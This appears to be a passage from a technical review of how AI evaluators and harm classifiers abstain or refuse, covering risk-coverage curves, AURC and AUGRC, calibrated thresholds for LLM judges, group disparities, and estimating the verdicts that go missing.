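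Chow's rule also depends on accurate probabilities. If an evaluator reports 99% confidence in verdicts that are right only 70% of the time, a threshold of 80% will accept all of them. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

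### From one threshold to a curve

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, describe an abstaining classifier as a pair of functions. One picks the label, and the other decides whether to give it. The classifier accepts an item when it gives the label, so:

selective risk = errors among accepted verdicts / number of accepted verdicts

Each pair of functions gives one point on a graph of risk against coverage. A classifier that accepts everything has full coverage and its ordinary error rate, while one that rejects everything makes no errors but is useless. El-Yaniv and Wiener study the best trade-off between these extremes that any learning method could guarantee. The curves in most evaluation papers describe only one model with one confidence score on one labelled test set.

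To draw a risk-coverage curve, an analyst collects a verdict, a confidence score and a gold label for every item, then sorts the verdicts from most to least confident. The threshold starts high enough to accept only the most confident verdict, so the selective risk is either 0% or 100%. The analyst then lowers the threshold to accept the next verdict, recalculates the risk, and repeats until every verdict is accepted.

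The table does this for two imaginary judges that each give ten verdicts and make two errors. Judge A's errors are its most and least confident verdicts (ranks 1 and 10), while Judge B's are in the middle (ranks 5 and 6). The table also gives the generalized risk, which is the number of errors among the accepted verdicts divided by all ten items instead of by the number accepted.

| Coverage | A: selective risk | A: generalized risk | B: selective risk | B: generalized risk |
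|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 50% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 30% | 33.3% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 40% | 25% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 20% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| 60% | 16.7% | 10% | 33.3% | 20% |
| 70% | 14.3% | 10% | 28.6% | 20% |
| 80% | 12.5% | 10% | 25% | 20% |
| 90% | 11.1% | 10% | 22.2% | 20% |
| 100% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Average | 30.3% | 11% | 14.9% | 11% |

Judge B is the better choice for an operator who needs verdicts on only 40% of items, because it makes no errors at that coverage. If the operator needs 90% coverage, Judge A is better because its error rate is half of Judge B's.

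The curve depends only on the order of the confidence scores. If an evaluator halved every score, its curve would stay the same, but Chow's rule would give different decisions. A good curve is therefore no evidence that an evaluator is right 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence.

The confidence score can come from a different model than the one that gives the verdict. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) had language models break scientific claims into smaller conditions. A separate model then estimated how strongly the evidence supported or contradicted each condition. The confidence score was the largest gap between support and contradiction on any essential condition. Raising the threshold cut the error rate substantially at moderate coverage, although the models differed little in plain accuracy. However, one well-supported condition can make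 the score high even when the evidence for another is missing.

### Reducing the curve to one number

Researchers who compare many methods usually want a single number for each curve, most commonly the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the average selective risk over all coverage levels. Lower is better, and in the table AURC is 0.303 for Judge A and 0.149 for Judge B. Franc and colleagues interpret AURC as the selective risk to expect if someone picks the target coverage at random.

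*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) proposes the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC) instead. AUGRC averages the generalized risk, which is the share of all items received that the system accepts and gets wrong. It is 0.11 for both judges.

If the confidence scores were random, the expected selective risk would be 20% at every coverage and AURC would be 0.20. By that standard, Judge A's confidence is worse than useless and Judge B's is helpful. AUGRC rates both as no better than random. Its formula shows why. Let a be accuracy and let q be the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen error:

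AUGRC = (1 − q) × a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

For both judges, a is 0.8. Judge A's top-ranked error outranks all eight correct verdicts and its other error outranks none, while each of Judge B's two errors outranks four. For both judges, q is therefore 0.5.

The formula gives 0.10 rather than 0.11 because it assumes a smooth curve. A plain average over the coverage levels exceeds the usual trapezoidal area by the error rate divided by twice the number of items, here 0.2 / 20 = 0.01 (Kuboyama, 2026, *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*). The gap shrinks as the test set grows, but it can change which of two models scores better, so a paper should state which version it uses.

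AURC gives more weight to confident errors than AUGRC does. Once the threshold admits an error, that error counts at every higher coverage. In AURC, its effect is greatest at low coverage, where few other verdicts dilute it. Judge A's top-ranked error adds 0.293 to its AURC and 0.10 to its AUGRC, while its last-ranked error adds 0.01 to each. With 1,000 verdicts, the most confident error would count about eleven times as much under AURC as one in the middle of the ranking, and about twice as much under AUGRC.

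Traub and colleagues object that AURC can therefore improve when an evaluator gets worse. Suppose Judge C makes three errors, at ranks 4, 5 and 6. It is less accurate than Judge A, and its confidence separates right judgments from wrong ones less well (q = 0.43). Yet its AURC is 0.259, better than Judge A's 0.303. AUGRC ranks the two correctly, giving Judge C 0.18 and Judge A 0.11.

They found a similar reversal between two methods on a standard set of small photographs. The method with higher accuracy and better-ordered confidence had the worse AURC, mainly because a few of its 446 errors were made with high confidence. The photographs behind those few errors were ambiguous or mislabeled. In a wider comparison of 13 confidence scores, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of six datasets.

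Wrong labels are a concern for AI evaluators too, because a confident "error" may be an item that the human reviewer mislabeled. An analyst who uses AURC should check the evaluator's most confident disagreements with the human labels by hand, since a few bad labels could change the result.

### Has the criticism of AURC been answered?

*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) shows that AURC is an error rate in which each error has the weight −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of items with equal or lower confidence. These weights average 1 over all items. The usual sample estimates of AURC are slightly biased but approach the true value as the sample grows. This work clarifies what AURC measures and supports estimating it from samples, but the formula contains the same steep weights that Traub and colleagues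 criticised.

A better defence is that confident errors may deserve extra weight, because nobody checks them. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) uses excess AURC, which subtracts the best AURC possible at the same accuracy. The paper tested detectors of Android malware on 30 months of new apps and also measured their F1, a score that combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The detector with the best F1 never had the most reliable confidence ranking. For most detectors, abstaining on the least confident cases lowered the F1 on the rest.

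Researchers still use both measures. In November 2026, *ShiftGuard*, a paper on image classification, reported AURC, while *Does Image Disagreement Help Decide Which Breast Ultrasound Predictions to Defer?* chose AUGRC as its main outcome. Both also report results at fixed levels of coverage, which are more useful to an operator. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) warns that a method can have a good area under the curve because it does well at 50% to 70% coverage and still be worse at 80%. Traub and colleagues accept selective risk as the right measure for a system with a fixed threshold. Their objection, which still stands, is only to averaging it over thresholds.

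If every error counts as 1, neither area reflects how serious the errors are. In the running example, a missed harmful output adds as much to the selective risk as a false alarm. Lei and colleagues prove that two systems can have equal accuracy and still differ in usefulness because one makes more serious mistakes. Generalized risk can weight errors by seriousness, but someone has to supply the weights.

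Comparing areas also takes many gold labels. If two evaluators give the same verdict on an item, its label cannot affect which is more accurate, but it can affect which has the lower AUGRC if they ranked the item differently. Kuboyama found that an analyst would have to read between 68% and 91% of the labels for a set of 10,000 images to be certain which confidence score had the lowest AUGRC.

### Why a safety refusal gives one point

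An analyst can draw a full curve only if every item has a verdict and a confidence score. When an evaluator abstains because its confidence is below a threshold, both exist, and lowering the threshold releases the withheld label. A safety refusal produces neither, so even lowering the threshold to zero would not recover a verdict. A provider's filter may calculate a score, but that score measures how dangerous the text looks rather than how likely the evaluator is to judge it correctly.

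Safety refusals also fall outside the usual theory of abstention. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, where the right label is unclear, from novelty rejection, where the model had little or no similar training data. A safety filter can block a nerve agent recipe even when it is neither ambiguous nor unfamiliar and any evaluator would have labelled it correctly.

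In the running example, the harm classifier therefore has one point, at 90% coverage and 5.3% selective risk. Its generalized risk is 4.8%, because it made 48 errors on 1,000 outputs. If the log contains a confidence score for each of the 900 verdicts, the analyst can raise the confidence threshold and draw the curve from 90% coverage downwards. The part between 90% and 100% would remain blank.

Calculating an ordinary AURC as if the answered items were the whole set can make a judge look better when it has not improved. Suppose a filter blocks the item on which Judge A made its most confident error. The other nine verdicts are unchanged, and the only remaining error is the one made with the lowest confidence. AURC over those nine is 0.012, down from 0.303 over all ten. An AURC that leaves out refusals should be reported with the coverage at which the curve stops.

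Even a confidence signal can produce a single point on the risk-coverage curve if it takes only two values. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) re-examines a yes-or-no flag based on a model's uncertainty during its reasoning. The flag accepted 221 of 300 answers, or 73.7%, and did not rank the answers within either the accepted or the rejected group. The earlier work had reported an area under the curve for this flag without making clear whether it covered the full range or stopped at 73.7% coverage. The new study calculated both, and for one combination of model and test, the flag beat all the simple alternatives only when the area stopped at 73.7%.

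Many commercial evaluators have the same limitation. Lei and colleagues wanted to rank the answers of 20 language models by confidence, but internal confidence was hard to get through the companies' interfaces, and asking the models to state their confidence could have changed how they behaved. For their main results, they instead gave every answer a confidence score of 1 and every refusal a 0.

Changing an evaluator's settings can add more points to the plot, but those points do not form a single curve. When Lei and colleagues turned on step-by-step reasoning in MiMo V2.5, it answered 69% of questions, up from 50%. Its accuracy on answerable questions rose from 60% to 74%, but it refused only 58% of the questions it should have refused, down from 82%. Moving a threshold would have changed only which questions the model answered, but turning on reasoning also changed the answers.

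Two evaluators, each measured at a single point, are easy to compare when one has both higher coverage and lower selective risk. Otherwise, the operator has to decide how bad a missing verdict is relative to an error, as in Chow's rule. Suppose a second classifier has 97% coverage and a selective risk of 6%. It makes about 58 errors per 1,000 outputs, ten more than the classifier in the running example, but leaves 70 fewer outputs without a verdict. It is the better choice if a missing verdict is more than about 15% as bad as an error. This assumes that all missing verdicts are equally bad, which is doubtful when 40 of the first classifier's 100 unanswered outputs are harmful.

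### How a good overall curve can hide poor group curves

The classifier's single point hides its worse performance on harmful outputs, because harmless outputs supply most of the verdicts. Coverage is 93% and selective risk is 5% for harmless outputs, compared with 60% coverage and 10% selective risk for harmful ones.

Whole curves can hide such differences too, as Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. They studied five sets of photographs, X-rays and text in which a misleading clue usually appears with the right label. In one set, a model had to detect fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube and miss the fluid in untreated patients. For each set, they drew one accuracy curve for all items and one for each combination of label and clue.

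Overall accuracy improved on all five sets as the models abstained more. In the group with the lowest accuracy at full coverage, the results were much worse:

- On celebrity photographs, where the task was to identify hair colour, accuracy in this group fell as the model abstained more.
- On online comments, where the task was to detect toxicity, it rose slightly at some thresholds and fell at others. The chest X-rays and a set of bird photographs gave similar results.
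- On pairs of sentences, where the task was to decide whether one follows from the other, accuracy in the worst group rose from 65% to 75% as overall coverage fell from 100% to 50%. In the next-worst group, it rose from 77% to 95%. The worst group's error rate was therefore one and a half times the other group's at first and five times as high afterwards.

This happens when errors are concentrated among confident verdicts. A higher threshold removes the least confident verdicts, whether they are right or wrong. If a model relies on a misleading clue, then in the group where the clue fails, its wrong answers may have high confidence and its right ones low confidence, so the threshold removes mostly right answers. Jones and colleagues prove this for a simple case. If confidence, counted as negative for errors, follows a symmetric distribution such as a bell curve, abstaining more raises a group's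 accuracy if it starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below.

The overall error rate can fall while the rate for one type of output rises, as in this invented example. An evaluator makes 90 errors on 900 ordinary outputs and 40 errors on 100 sarcastic ones, an overall error rate of 13%. The operator then raises the threshold until the evaluator gives a verdict on only half of the outputs. It now makes 10 errors on 470 ordinary outputs and 15 errors on 30 sarcastic ones. The overall error rate falls to 5%, but the rate for sarcastic outputs rises from 40% to 50%.

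Jones and colleagues measure how much of the harm comes from unequal abstention by comparing each model with a reference that accepts the same numbers of right and wrong verdicts but picks them at random, regardless of group. In the invented example, this reference would have an error rate of about 19% on sarcastic outputs instead of 50%. The real models did substantially worse than the reference on their worst groups.

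These were image classifiers and small language models from 2020, so the size of the effect in current evaluators is uncertain. But a similar clue misled the AI judge in the joint test by government AI safety institutes, where it accepted harmful responses because they opened with a warning. If a judge is confident about such responses, raising its threshold will keep those errors and discard less confident verdicts that may be right.

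Jones and colleagues reduced the problem by retraining their models to minimise the error in the worst group instead of the average error. Accuracy at full coverage became more similar across groups, and abstaining then consistently improved accuracy in the worst groups. But this method requires group labels during training, and an operator who rents an evaluator from a provider usually cannot retrain it.

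That operator can still plot a separate curve for each topic, language and gold label. Each curve should show the group's own coverage, because a single threshold may accept most items in one group and few in another. *Does Image Disagreement Help Decide Which Breast Ultrasound Predictions to Defer?* does this for a fixed threshold, reporting the share of patients with each diagnosis who received a prediction and the number of cancers the model still labelled benign. Even a statistical guarantee that a threshold keeps the average error rate below a limit does not ensure that each group's error rate stays below it.

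## Can an evaluator be made to abstain with a guarantee?

An operator can choose a confidence threshold so that the error rate among accepted verdicts will probably stay below a set limit. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, worked out how to do this for language models that judge other models, and several papers from 2026 build on their method. It has four steps:

1. The judge gives every item a verdict and a confidence score.
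2. People label a random sample of items, called the calibration set.
3. A statistical test on the calibration set finds the lowest threshold at which the judge's verdicts match the human labels often enough.
4. On new items, the operator accepts each verdict whose confidence reaches the threshold. Otherwise the judge abstains, or the item goes to a stronger judge.

### The test that sets the threshold

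Suppose an operator wants at most 10% of accepted verdicts to disagree with the human labels. Picking the lowest threshold that meets this limit on the calibration set doesn't guarantee that it will hold on new data, because the threshold may have passed by luck. When Jung and colleagues picked thresholds this way for GPT-4-turbo on TL;DR, a set of paired summaries, the judge reached 90% agreement on the test items in only 47.5% of 1,000 random splits of the data.

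Their own test adds a margin of safety. For a given threshold, let n be the number of calibration items the judge would accept and k the number of those it gets wrong. The test calculates an upper bound on the true error rate:

upper bound = the largest R for which P(k or fewer errors in n items, if the true error rate is R) ≥ δ

The threshold passes if this bound is no higher than the error limit, α. δ is the chance that an unlucky calibration set leads to a threshold that is too low, and it is set to 10% in the main experiments. With 5 errors in 100 accepted items, the bound is 9.1%, so the threshold passes a 10% limit. With 6 errors, the bound is 10.3% and the threshold fails.

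If an operator tests many thresholds and keeps the best, each test is another chance for a bad threshold to pass by luck. Jung and colleagues therefore test thresholds in a fixed order, from the strictest downwards, and stop at the first failure. The operator can then end up with a threshold that is too low only if the first bad one in that order passes its test, and the chance of that is at most δ.

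Even with no errors, the bound drops below 10% only when the judge accepts at least 22 calibration items. A test that starts at a confidence threshold of 0.999 could fail immediately if fewer than 22 items score that high. The operator should choose a lower starting threshold before looking at the labels.

The resulting guarantee has two parts. With probability at least 1 − δ over the random choice of calibration set, the chosen threshold λ satisfies

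P(verdict = human label | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

α limits the selective risk, and δ is the chance that the limit does not hold. The guarantee applies to the average over accepted verdicts, so some of them can be much less reliable than 1 − α. When several people label an item, the human label is the majority choice.

### Better confidence scores and cheaper judges

The test works with any confidence score, but an unreliable score makes the judge abstain more often. Jung and colleagues studied judges that pick the better of two responses and found them overconfident. On AlpacaEval, a set of instructions for chat assistants, the probability GPT-4-turbo gave its chosen label differed from its accuracy by 22 percentage points on average.

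Their alternative, Simulated Annotators, prompts the judge five times. Each prompt shows five choices by a human annotator and asks the judge to predict that person's next choice. The average of the five predictions gives both the verdict and its confidence. This reduced the gap on AlpacaEval to 9.5 points. Replacing the annotators' choices with random ones still reduced it to 11.3 points, so most of the improvement did not depend on real human preferences.

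To save money, they arranged three judges in a cascade. Mistral-7B, the cheapest, evaluates every item. Items on which it is not confident enough go to GPT-3.5-turbo, and those on which GPT-3.5-turbo is also not confident enough go to GPT-4-turbo. Each judge has its own threshold, calibrated only on items that the earlier judges escalated. Each test uses a third of δ, so the chance that any of the three thresholds is too low is at most δ. The cascade's error rate is a weighted average of the judges' error rates, so it cannot exceed the highest of them.

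On a subset of Chatbot Arena, a collection of conversations between users and chatbots, GPT-4-turbo alone agreed with people on 77.8% of items. The cascade judged 79.1% of items and agreed with people on over 80% of those. Its two cheaper models supplied 88.1% of the verdicts. Raising the target to 85% reduced coverage to 63.2% of items, and the cascade met that target in 91% of runs.

How much the cascade saves depends on the baseline. At the 85% target, the cascade with five prompts per judge cost 43% less than GPT-4-turbo with five prompts, but 2.8 times as much as a single GPT-4-turbo call per item. With one prompt per judge, it cost about a third less than that single call and still covered 60.9% of items.

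The abstentions were reasonably well placed. Jung and colleagues collected three to five new human labels per item. On average, 90% of annotators chose the majority label on items the cascade judged, compared with 82% on items where it abstained. Some abstentions therefore fell on items with no clear right answer.

### Accepting more verdicts with a weaker guarantee

With a 10% limit and 100 accepted calibration items, the test in *Trust or Escalate* allows five errors. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, allow nine. Their rule picks the lowest confidence threshold at which

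errors ≤ α × accepted items − 1

The guarantee is weaker in return. It limits the error rate averaged over all possible calibration sets, but has no δ to limit how often a single set leads to an error rate above the limit. In a test on MT-Bench with a specialised judge, the error rate averaged 9.8% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so it probably exceeded the 10% limit in nearly half of the runs.

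SCOPE also computes the confidence score differently, by showing the judge each pair of responses in both orders and averaging the probabilities the judge gives each response. A judge that prefers whichever response comes first ends up near 50%, so it abstains.

Badshah and colleagues tested four open-weight judges on 2,000 comparisons from each of three benchmarks, using half of each set for calibration. With a 10% limit, average error was between 9.7% and 9.9%. Coverage depended heavily on the judge and the data:

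- On MT-Bench, which tests conversations of more than one turn, it ranged from 25% to 54%.
- On Chatbot Arena, it ranged from 43% to 58%.
- On RewardBench, whose comparisons are easier, it ranged from 59% to 98%.

The two judges tested on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of comparisons focused on safety, gave verdicts on only 14% and 20% of items.

On MT-Bench, SCOPE covered more items than *Trust or Escalate*, which covered 17% to 23%. The comparison gives SCOPE an advantage, because *Trust or Escalate* had to meet a stricter guarantee using a confidence score that could take only three values.

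The proof of SCOPE's guarantee also has a gap, because it assumes that the threshold does as well on new items as on the calibration items used to choose it. If a judge's verdicts and confidence scores are both random, its ten most confident verdicts will all be right in at least one calibration set in about a thousand, which is enough to pass the rule with a 10% limit. Half of the verdicts it then gives on new items will be wrong. With most other calibration sets, the rule accepts none of the judge's verdicts, so the error rate among all accepted verdicts is 50%. The real judges had informative confidence scores and 1,000 calibration items each, and their average error stayed below the limit.

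### Searching for evidence before abstaining

An evaluator may be uncertain because it lacks a fact it could look up. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) had judges decide whether answers to factual questions were correct. If the judge's confidence is below a first threshold, the system searches the web and gives the judge the top three results. The judge then tries again and abstains if its confidence is below a second threshold.

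The method uses the same kind of upper bound as *Trust or Escalate*, with δ at 5%, and picks the pair of thresholds that accepts the most verdicts. The tests used four sets of 2,000 questions. With a 20% limit on the error rate, the judge Qwen3-8B covered 82% of Natural Questions and 74% of HotpotQA when it assessed answers from the same model, with an error rate of 18% on both. Without the search, it covered only 7% and 5%.

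The guarantee does not fully cover these figures, because Badshah and colleagues prove it for one pair of thresholds fixed in advance, while their main results come from a search over many pairs. The search again makes it more likely that a pair looks good by chance. When they correct for this, coverage falls from 82% to 5% on Natural Questions and from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA. They point out that the correction is much stricter than necessary, because neighbouring pairs accept almost the same items. An operator who needs a proven guarantee would have to accept the lower coverage or test a few pairs chosen beforehand.

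The gold labels are another weakness. In the main results, a small language model decided whether each answer matched the reference answer. The guarantee therefore limits disagreement with that model, which can make mistakes.

### Choosing among more than two responses

Evaluators sometimes have to pick the best of many responses. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides this task into two stages. The first finds how long a shortlist must be to have at least a 90% chance of containing the response people prefer, by checking how highly the judge ranked that response in each calibration item. In the second stage, the judge picks one response from the shortlist if its score is far enough ahead of the runner-up's, and otherwise abstains. The test from *Trust or Escalate* sets the required lead, using only calibration items whose shortlist contains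 the response people prefer.

If each stage is right 90% of the time, the final choice should be right at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. This also assumes that a larger lead does not make the favourite more likely to be missing from the shortlist. Li and colleagues checked this on real data and found that the favourite was missing less often as the lead grew.

The tests of the method used four datasets, with 5, 10 or 20 candidates per item. With ten candidates, GPT-OSS-120B judged 64% to 72% of items and agreed with the gold labels on 88% to 90% of those. It met the 81% target in at least 95% of runs. However, the gold label was the response that had won the most pairwise human comparisons, not one that people had chosen as the best of ten. Where a question had too few candidates, models wrote the extra ones.

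Li and colleagues argue that the one-stage method fails with many candidates because higher confidence no longer means higher agreement. In theory, that should reduce coverage without breaking the guarantee, because testing thresholds in a fixed order does not require agreement to rise with confidence. Some of their evidence is also inconsistent. For one judge on Chatbot Arena, they report that one-stage agreement averaged 74% with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, yet reached 81% in 47.6% of runs. With that average and spread, at most about 13% of runs could have reached 81%. The results for the two-stage method are more convincing than the comparison with the one-stage method.

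The table gives one result for each method. The tasks and limits differ, so it does not rank them.

| Method | Judge | Data | Error limit | Measured error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trust or Escalate* | Cascade ending in GPT-4-turbo | Chatbot Arena | 15% | 14.2% | 63% |
| *SCOPE* | Llama-3.1-70B | Chatbot Arena | 10% | 9.9% | 58% |
| *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* | Qwen3-8B | HotpotQA | 20% | 18% | 74% |
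| *Localize-Then-Decide* | GPT-OSS-120B | Chatbot Arena, ten candidates | 19% | 12% | 64% |

Independent use of the cascade has given mixed results. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) combined it with a new confidence score and set a target of 85% agreement. With one set of three judges, agreement reached the target in 94.8% of runs on AlpacaEval and 92.7% on Chatbot Arena, but only 79.2% on TL;DR and 51.6% on HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. These failures do not necessarily contradict the theorem, which concerns the long-run error rate. If true agreement is barely above 85%, chance will push many finite test sets below it. But an operator's batches are finite too, so they can miss the target even when the guarantee holds.

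### What the guarantee leaves out

None of these methods guarantees a minimum coverage or limits the error rate on items where the judge abstains. A judge that always abstains would therefore satisfy every guarantee. SCOPE's smallest judge gave a verdict on only 2.3% of items in JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons in subjects such as mathematics and coding. The operator needs other evidence about the items on which a judge abstains, such as human review of a sample.

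A limit on all errors is also a poor safeguard when harm is rare. The lazy classifier in the running example, which labels everything harmless, would satisfy a 10% limit. An operator concerned about missed harm can run the same test on harmful calibration items alone and count the misses. This would limit the share of judged harmful outputs that the evaluator wrongly clears, but it would not cover harmful outputs that receive no verdict.

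The calibration items must also come from the same mix as later items. Jung and colleagues broke this condition by calibrating on responses from some chatbots and testing on responses from others. The cascade still met its target in more than 90% of runs, though coverage at the 85% target fell to 55.4%. A change in item difficulty had a worse effect. When Badshah and colleagues calibrated SCOPE on RewardBench and applied the threshold to Chatbot Arena, one judge's error rate rose to 20.3%, twice the limit. The judge still accepted 98% of its verdicts, so the problem could not be seen from its abstention rate.

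Even with the right mix, the limit covers only the average, and the smaller a group is, the higher its error rate can be. If a group supplies a share w of the accepted verdicts, an overall limit of α allows an error rate in that group as high as

α / w

or 100% if the formula gives more than that. With a 10% limit, a language that supplies a tenth of the accepted verdicts could therefore have nothing but errors. In a milder case, an evaluator might be wrong on 5% of accepted English items and 40% of accepted Yoruba items. If Yoruba makes up 10% of accepted verdicts, the overall error rate is 8.5%, within the limit. If its share later grows to 30%, the overall rate becomes 15.5%, although the evaluator itself has not changed.

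The operator can calibrate a separate threshold for each language, but this requires many more labels. With a 10% limit and a δ of 10%, each language needs at least 22 accepted calibration items even if the evaluator makes no errors. In a ten-language test, the operator can use a δ of 1% for each language so that all ten limits hold together with 90% probability. This raises the minimum to 44 accepted items per language, or 440 in total, and any errors raise it further.

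### When a judge refuses before giving a confidence score

All four methods assume that the judge produces a confidence score for every item. Refusals have no such score, and none of the methods includes a rule for them. Some methods call the judge several times per item, and the filter might block only some of those calls. The operator would then have to decide whether four of the five simulated annotators, or one of SCOPE's two orders, is enough.

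These methods can produce a verdict from a model that is inclined to refuse. SCOPE uses only the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the first word of the reply and rescales them to add up to 100%. Suppose a judge gives "A" a probability of 0.09% and "B" 0.01%, with almost all the rest on words that begin a refusal. After rescaling, "A" has 90%. If the judge favors the same response this strongly when the order is swapped, the operator may accept a confident verdict from a judge that would have declined to answer. Recording the combined probability of "A" and "B" before rescaling would reveal such cases.

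A simple extension is to give every refusal a confidence below all thresholds, so it counts as an abstention. With a single judge, this leaves the test in *Trust or Escalate* unchanged, because the test uses only accepted verdicts. The guarantee still holds for those verdicts if later refusals follow the same pattern, but refused items lower coverage.

In a cascade, if the first judge's refusals go to the second judge, the second judge's calibration set must include them. Otherwise its threshold would be based only on items the first judge found difficult, while in use it would also receive items that a filter had blocked. A second judge from the same provider may have the same filter, so it helps to choose one from another provider.

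The guarantee also depends on the filter staying the same. Suppose an operator calibrates the classifier in the running example while a filter blocks 100 of every 1,000 outputs, and the provider then removes the filter. Those 100 outputs now receive verdicts, but the operator set the threshold without any outputs like them. If the classifier accepts all of these verdicts and half of them are wrong, its error rate rises from 5.3% to 9.8%. A stricter filter can also raise the error rate, by removing items that the classifier judged correctly. The operator should recalibrate whenever the refusal rate changes noticeably, even if the judge and its instructions stay the same.

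## Can missing verdicts be recovered, or only bounded?

After a test is over, people can still read an unanswered output to find out whether it was harmful. Finding out what verdict the evaluator would have given is harder and sometimes impossible.

### Reviewing a random sample

In the running example, the harm classifier returned no verdict on 100 of 1,000 outputs. Suppose the analyst does not know that 40 of these are harmful and asks reviewers to label 25 of them, drawn at random. If the reviewers find 10 harmful outputs, the estimated harm rate among the unanswered outputs is 40%. The rate among the answered outputs is 6.7%, so the overall rate is

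0.9 × 6.7% + 0.1 × 40% = 10%

which is the true figure. A sample of 25 is small, and the 95% confidence interval for the unanswered outputs runs from about 23% to 57%. But these outputs are only a tenth of the set, so the overall harm rate is still between about 8.3% and 11.7%. Reviewing 50 outputs instead of 25 would cut the margin on the overall rate from 1.7 points to about 1 point.

The 6.7% comes from gold labels for the answered outputs. An analyst who has only the classifier's verdicts would add the estimated 40 harmful outputs to the 96 flags and report 13.6%. The sample corrects for missing verdicts but not for wrong ones, so reviewers also need to label some flagged and cleared outputs.

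The outputs to be reviewed must be chosen at random. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, argues that the assumption of missing at random is rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment, where chance decides which outcomes stay hidden. Random selection makes the assumption credible here too, because chance decides which outputs go unreviewed. This no longer holds if reviewers skip the most disturbing or technical outputs, so the analyst should treat skipped outputs as still missing.

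The sample also shows how well the whole checking system works. If unanswered outputs reach users, the system stops 54 of an estimated 100 harmful outputs, and its sensitivity is between about 46% and 65%. But the reviewers' labels don't show whether the classifier would have flagged the 10 harmful outputs they found.

### The score an evaluator would earn if it had to answer

Choe and colleagues treat the hidden verdicts as missing data. They define the counterfactual score as the average score a classifier would earn if it could not abstain. In one example, a hospital compares AI assistants that read scans and pass some of them to a radiologist. The hospital may occasionally have to rely on the AI for those scans too, so it needs to know how good the hidden predictions are. An operator who plans to remove an evaluator's option to abstain needs to know this too.

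An older measure, by Filipe Condessa and coauthors, counts an abstention in the classifier's favour if the hidden verdict was wrong, because abstaining was then the right decision. Choe and colleagues compare the two measures on a pair of classifiers that each abstain on 40 of 100 items. The first would have been right on 80% of those items and the second on 60%. The first has the higher counterfactual score (90% against 80%), but the second does better on the older measure (72% against 66%). The counterfactual score is the better choice if someone may use the hidden verdicts, and the older measure is better if nobody will.

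The counterfactual score can be estimated only if the hidden scores are missing at random. Let X be the whole input, let M be 1 if the evaluator returned a verdict and 0 if not, and let S be 1 if its verdict is right, or would have been. Choe and colleagues prove that S and M are unrelated among items with the same X, provided that the test data are independent of the training data:

1. The evaluator is fixed before the test, so X determines both the verdict it would give and its chance of giving one.
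2. S therefore depends only on X and the gold label.
3. M depends only on X and on a random draw that has nothing to do with the gold label.
4. Once X is fixed, only the gold label can change S and only the random draw can change M.

An evaluator can avoid the items it would get wrong only by reacting to something in the input, and X contains the whole input.

The proof fails if the evaluator saw the gold labels in training, which is a risk with public benchmarks. The proof also assumes that the input fixes the hidden verdict. A language model that reasons before answering may reason differently each time it reads the same item. If the reasoning that ends in a refusal would otherwise have ended in a wrong verdict, S and M are related even when X is the same. Running the evaluator at temperature 0 reduces this problem.

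The method also requires positivity. If the evaluator never answers certain inputs, its hidden verdicts on them could all be right or all be wrong, and the log would be the same.

### Weighting and doubly robust estimation

Suppose an evaluator answers a random half of 200 biology items and all 800 other items. It is right on 80 of the 100 biology items it answers and on 760 of the others. Its selective accuracy is 840 / 900, or 93.3%, which is too high because biology, its weaker topic, is under-represented among the verdicts.

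Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by counting each verdict in inverse proportion to its chance of appearing. Each biology verdict counts twice and each other verdict once, so the estimate is (160 + 760) / 1,000, or 92%. In general, if e(X) is the chance of a verdict, the estimate is the average over all items of

M × S / e(X)

Among items with the same X, a share e(X) receives a verdict, and each verdict counts 1 / e(X) times. The two factors cancel, which leaves the average of S over all items. This requires S and M to be unrelated given X, and it requires positivity, which means that e(X) is never zero.

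The analyst could instead predict the score of every item from the answered ones. Predicting 80% for biology and 95% for the rest also gives 92%. Both methods depend on an estimate that could be wrong, either of the chance of a verdict or of the score. The doubly robust estimator combines them. If m(X) is the predicted score, it is the average over all items of

m(X) + M × (S − m(X)) / e(X)

The first term is the prediction. The second uses the answered items to correct the prediction's errors, with the same weights as before.

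Suppose the analyst ignores topic and predicts 93.3% for every item, but knows the true chances of a verdict. The predictions are 13.3 too high in total for the 100 answered biology items and 13.3 too low in total for the other 800. Each answered biology item counts twice, so the correction is (−26.7 + 13.3) / 1,000, or −1.3 points, which again brings the estimate to 92%. If the predictions are right but the chances of a verdict are wrong, the prediction errors within each topic add up to zero and the estimate is still 92%.

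For any given X, the bias of the estimator is

(true average score − m) × (true chance of a verdict − e) / e

The bias is zero if either estimate is right, and small if both are nearly right. For example, if the predicted score is 10 points too low and the analyst puts the chance of a verdict at 45% when it is actually 50%, the bias is about 1 point.

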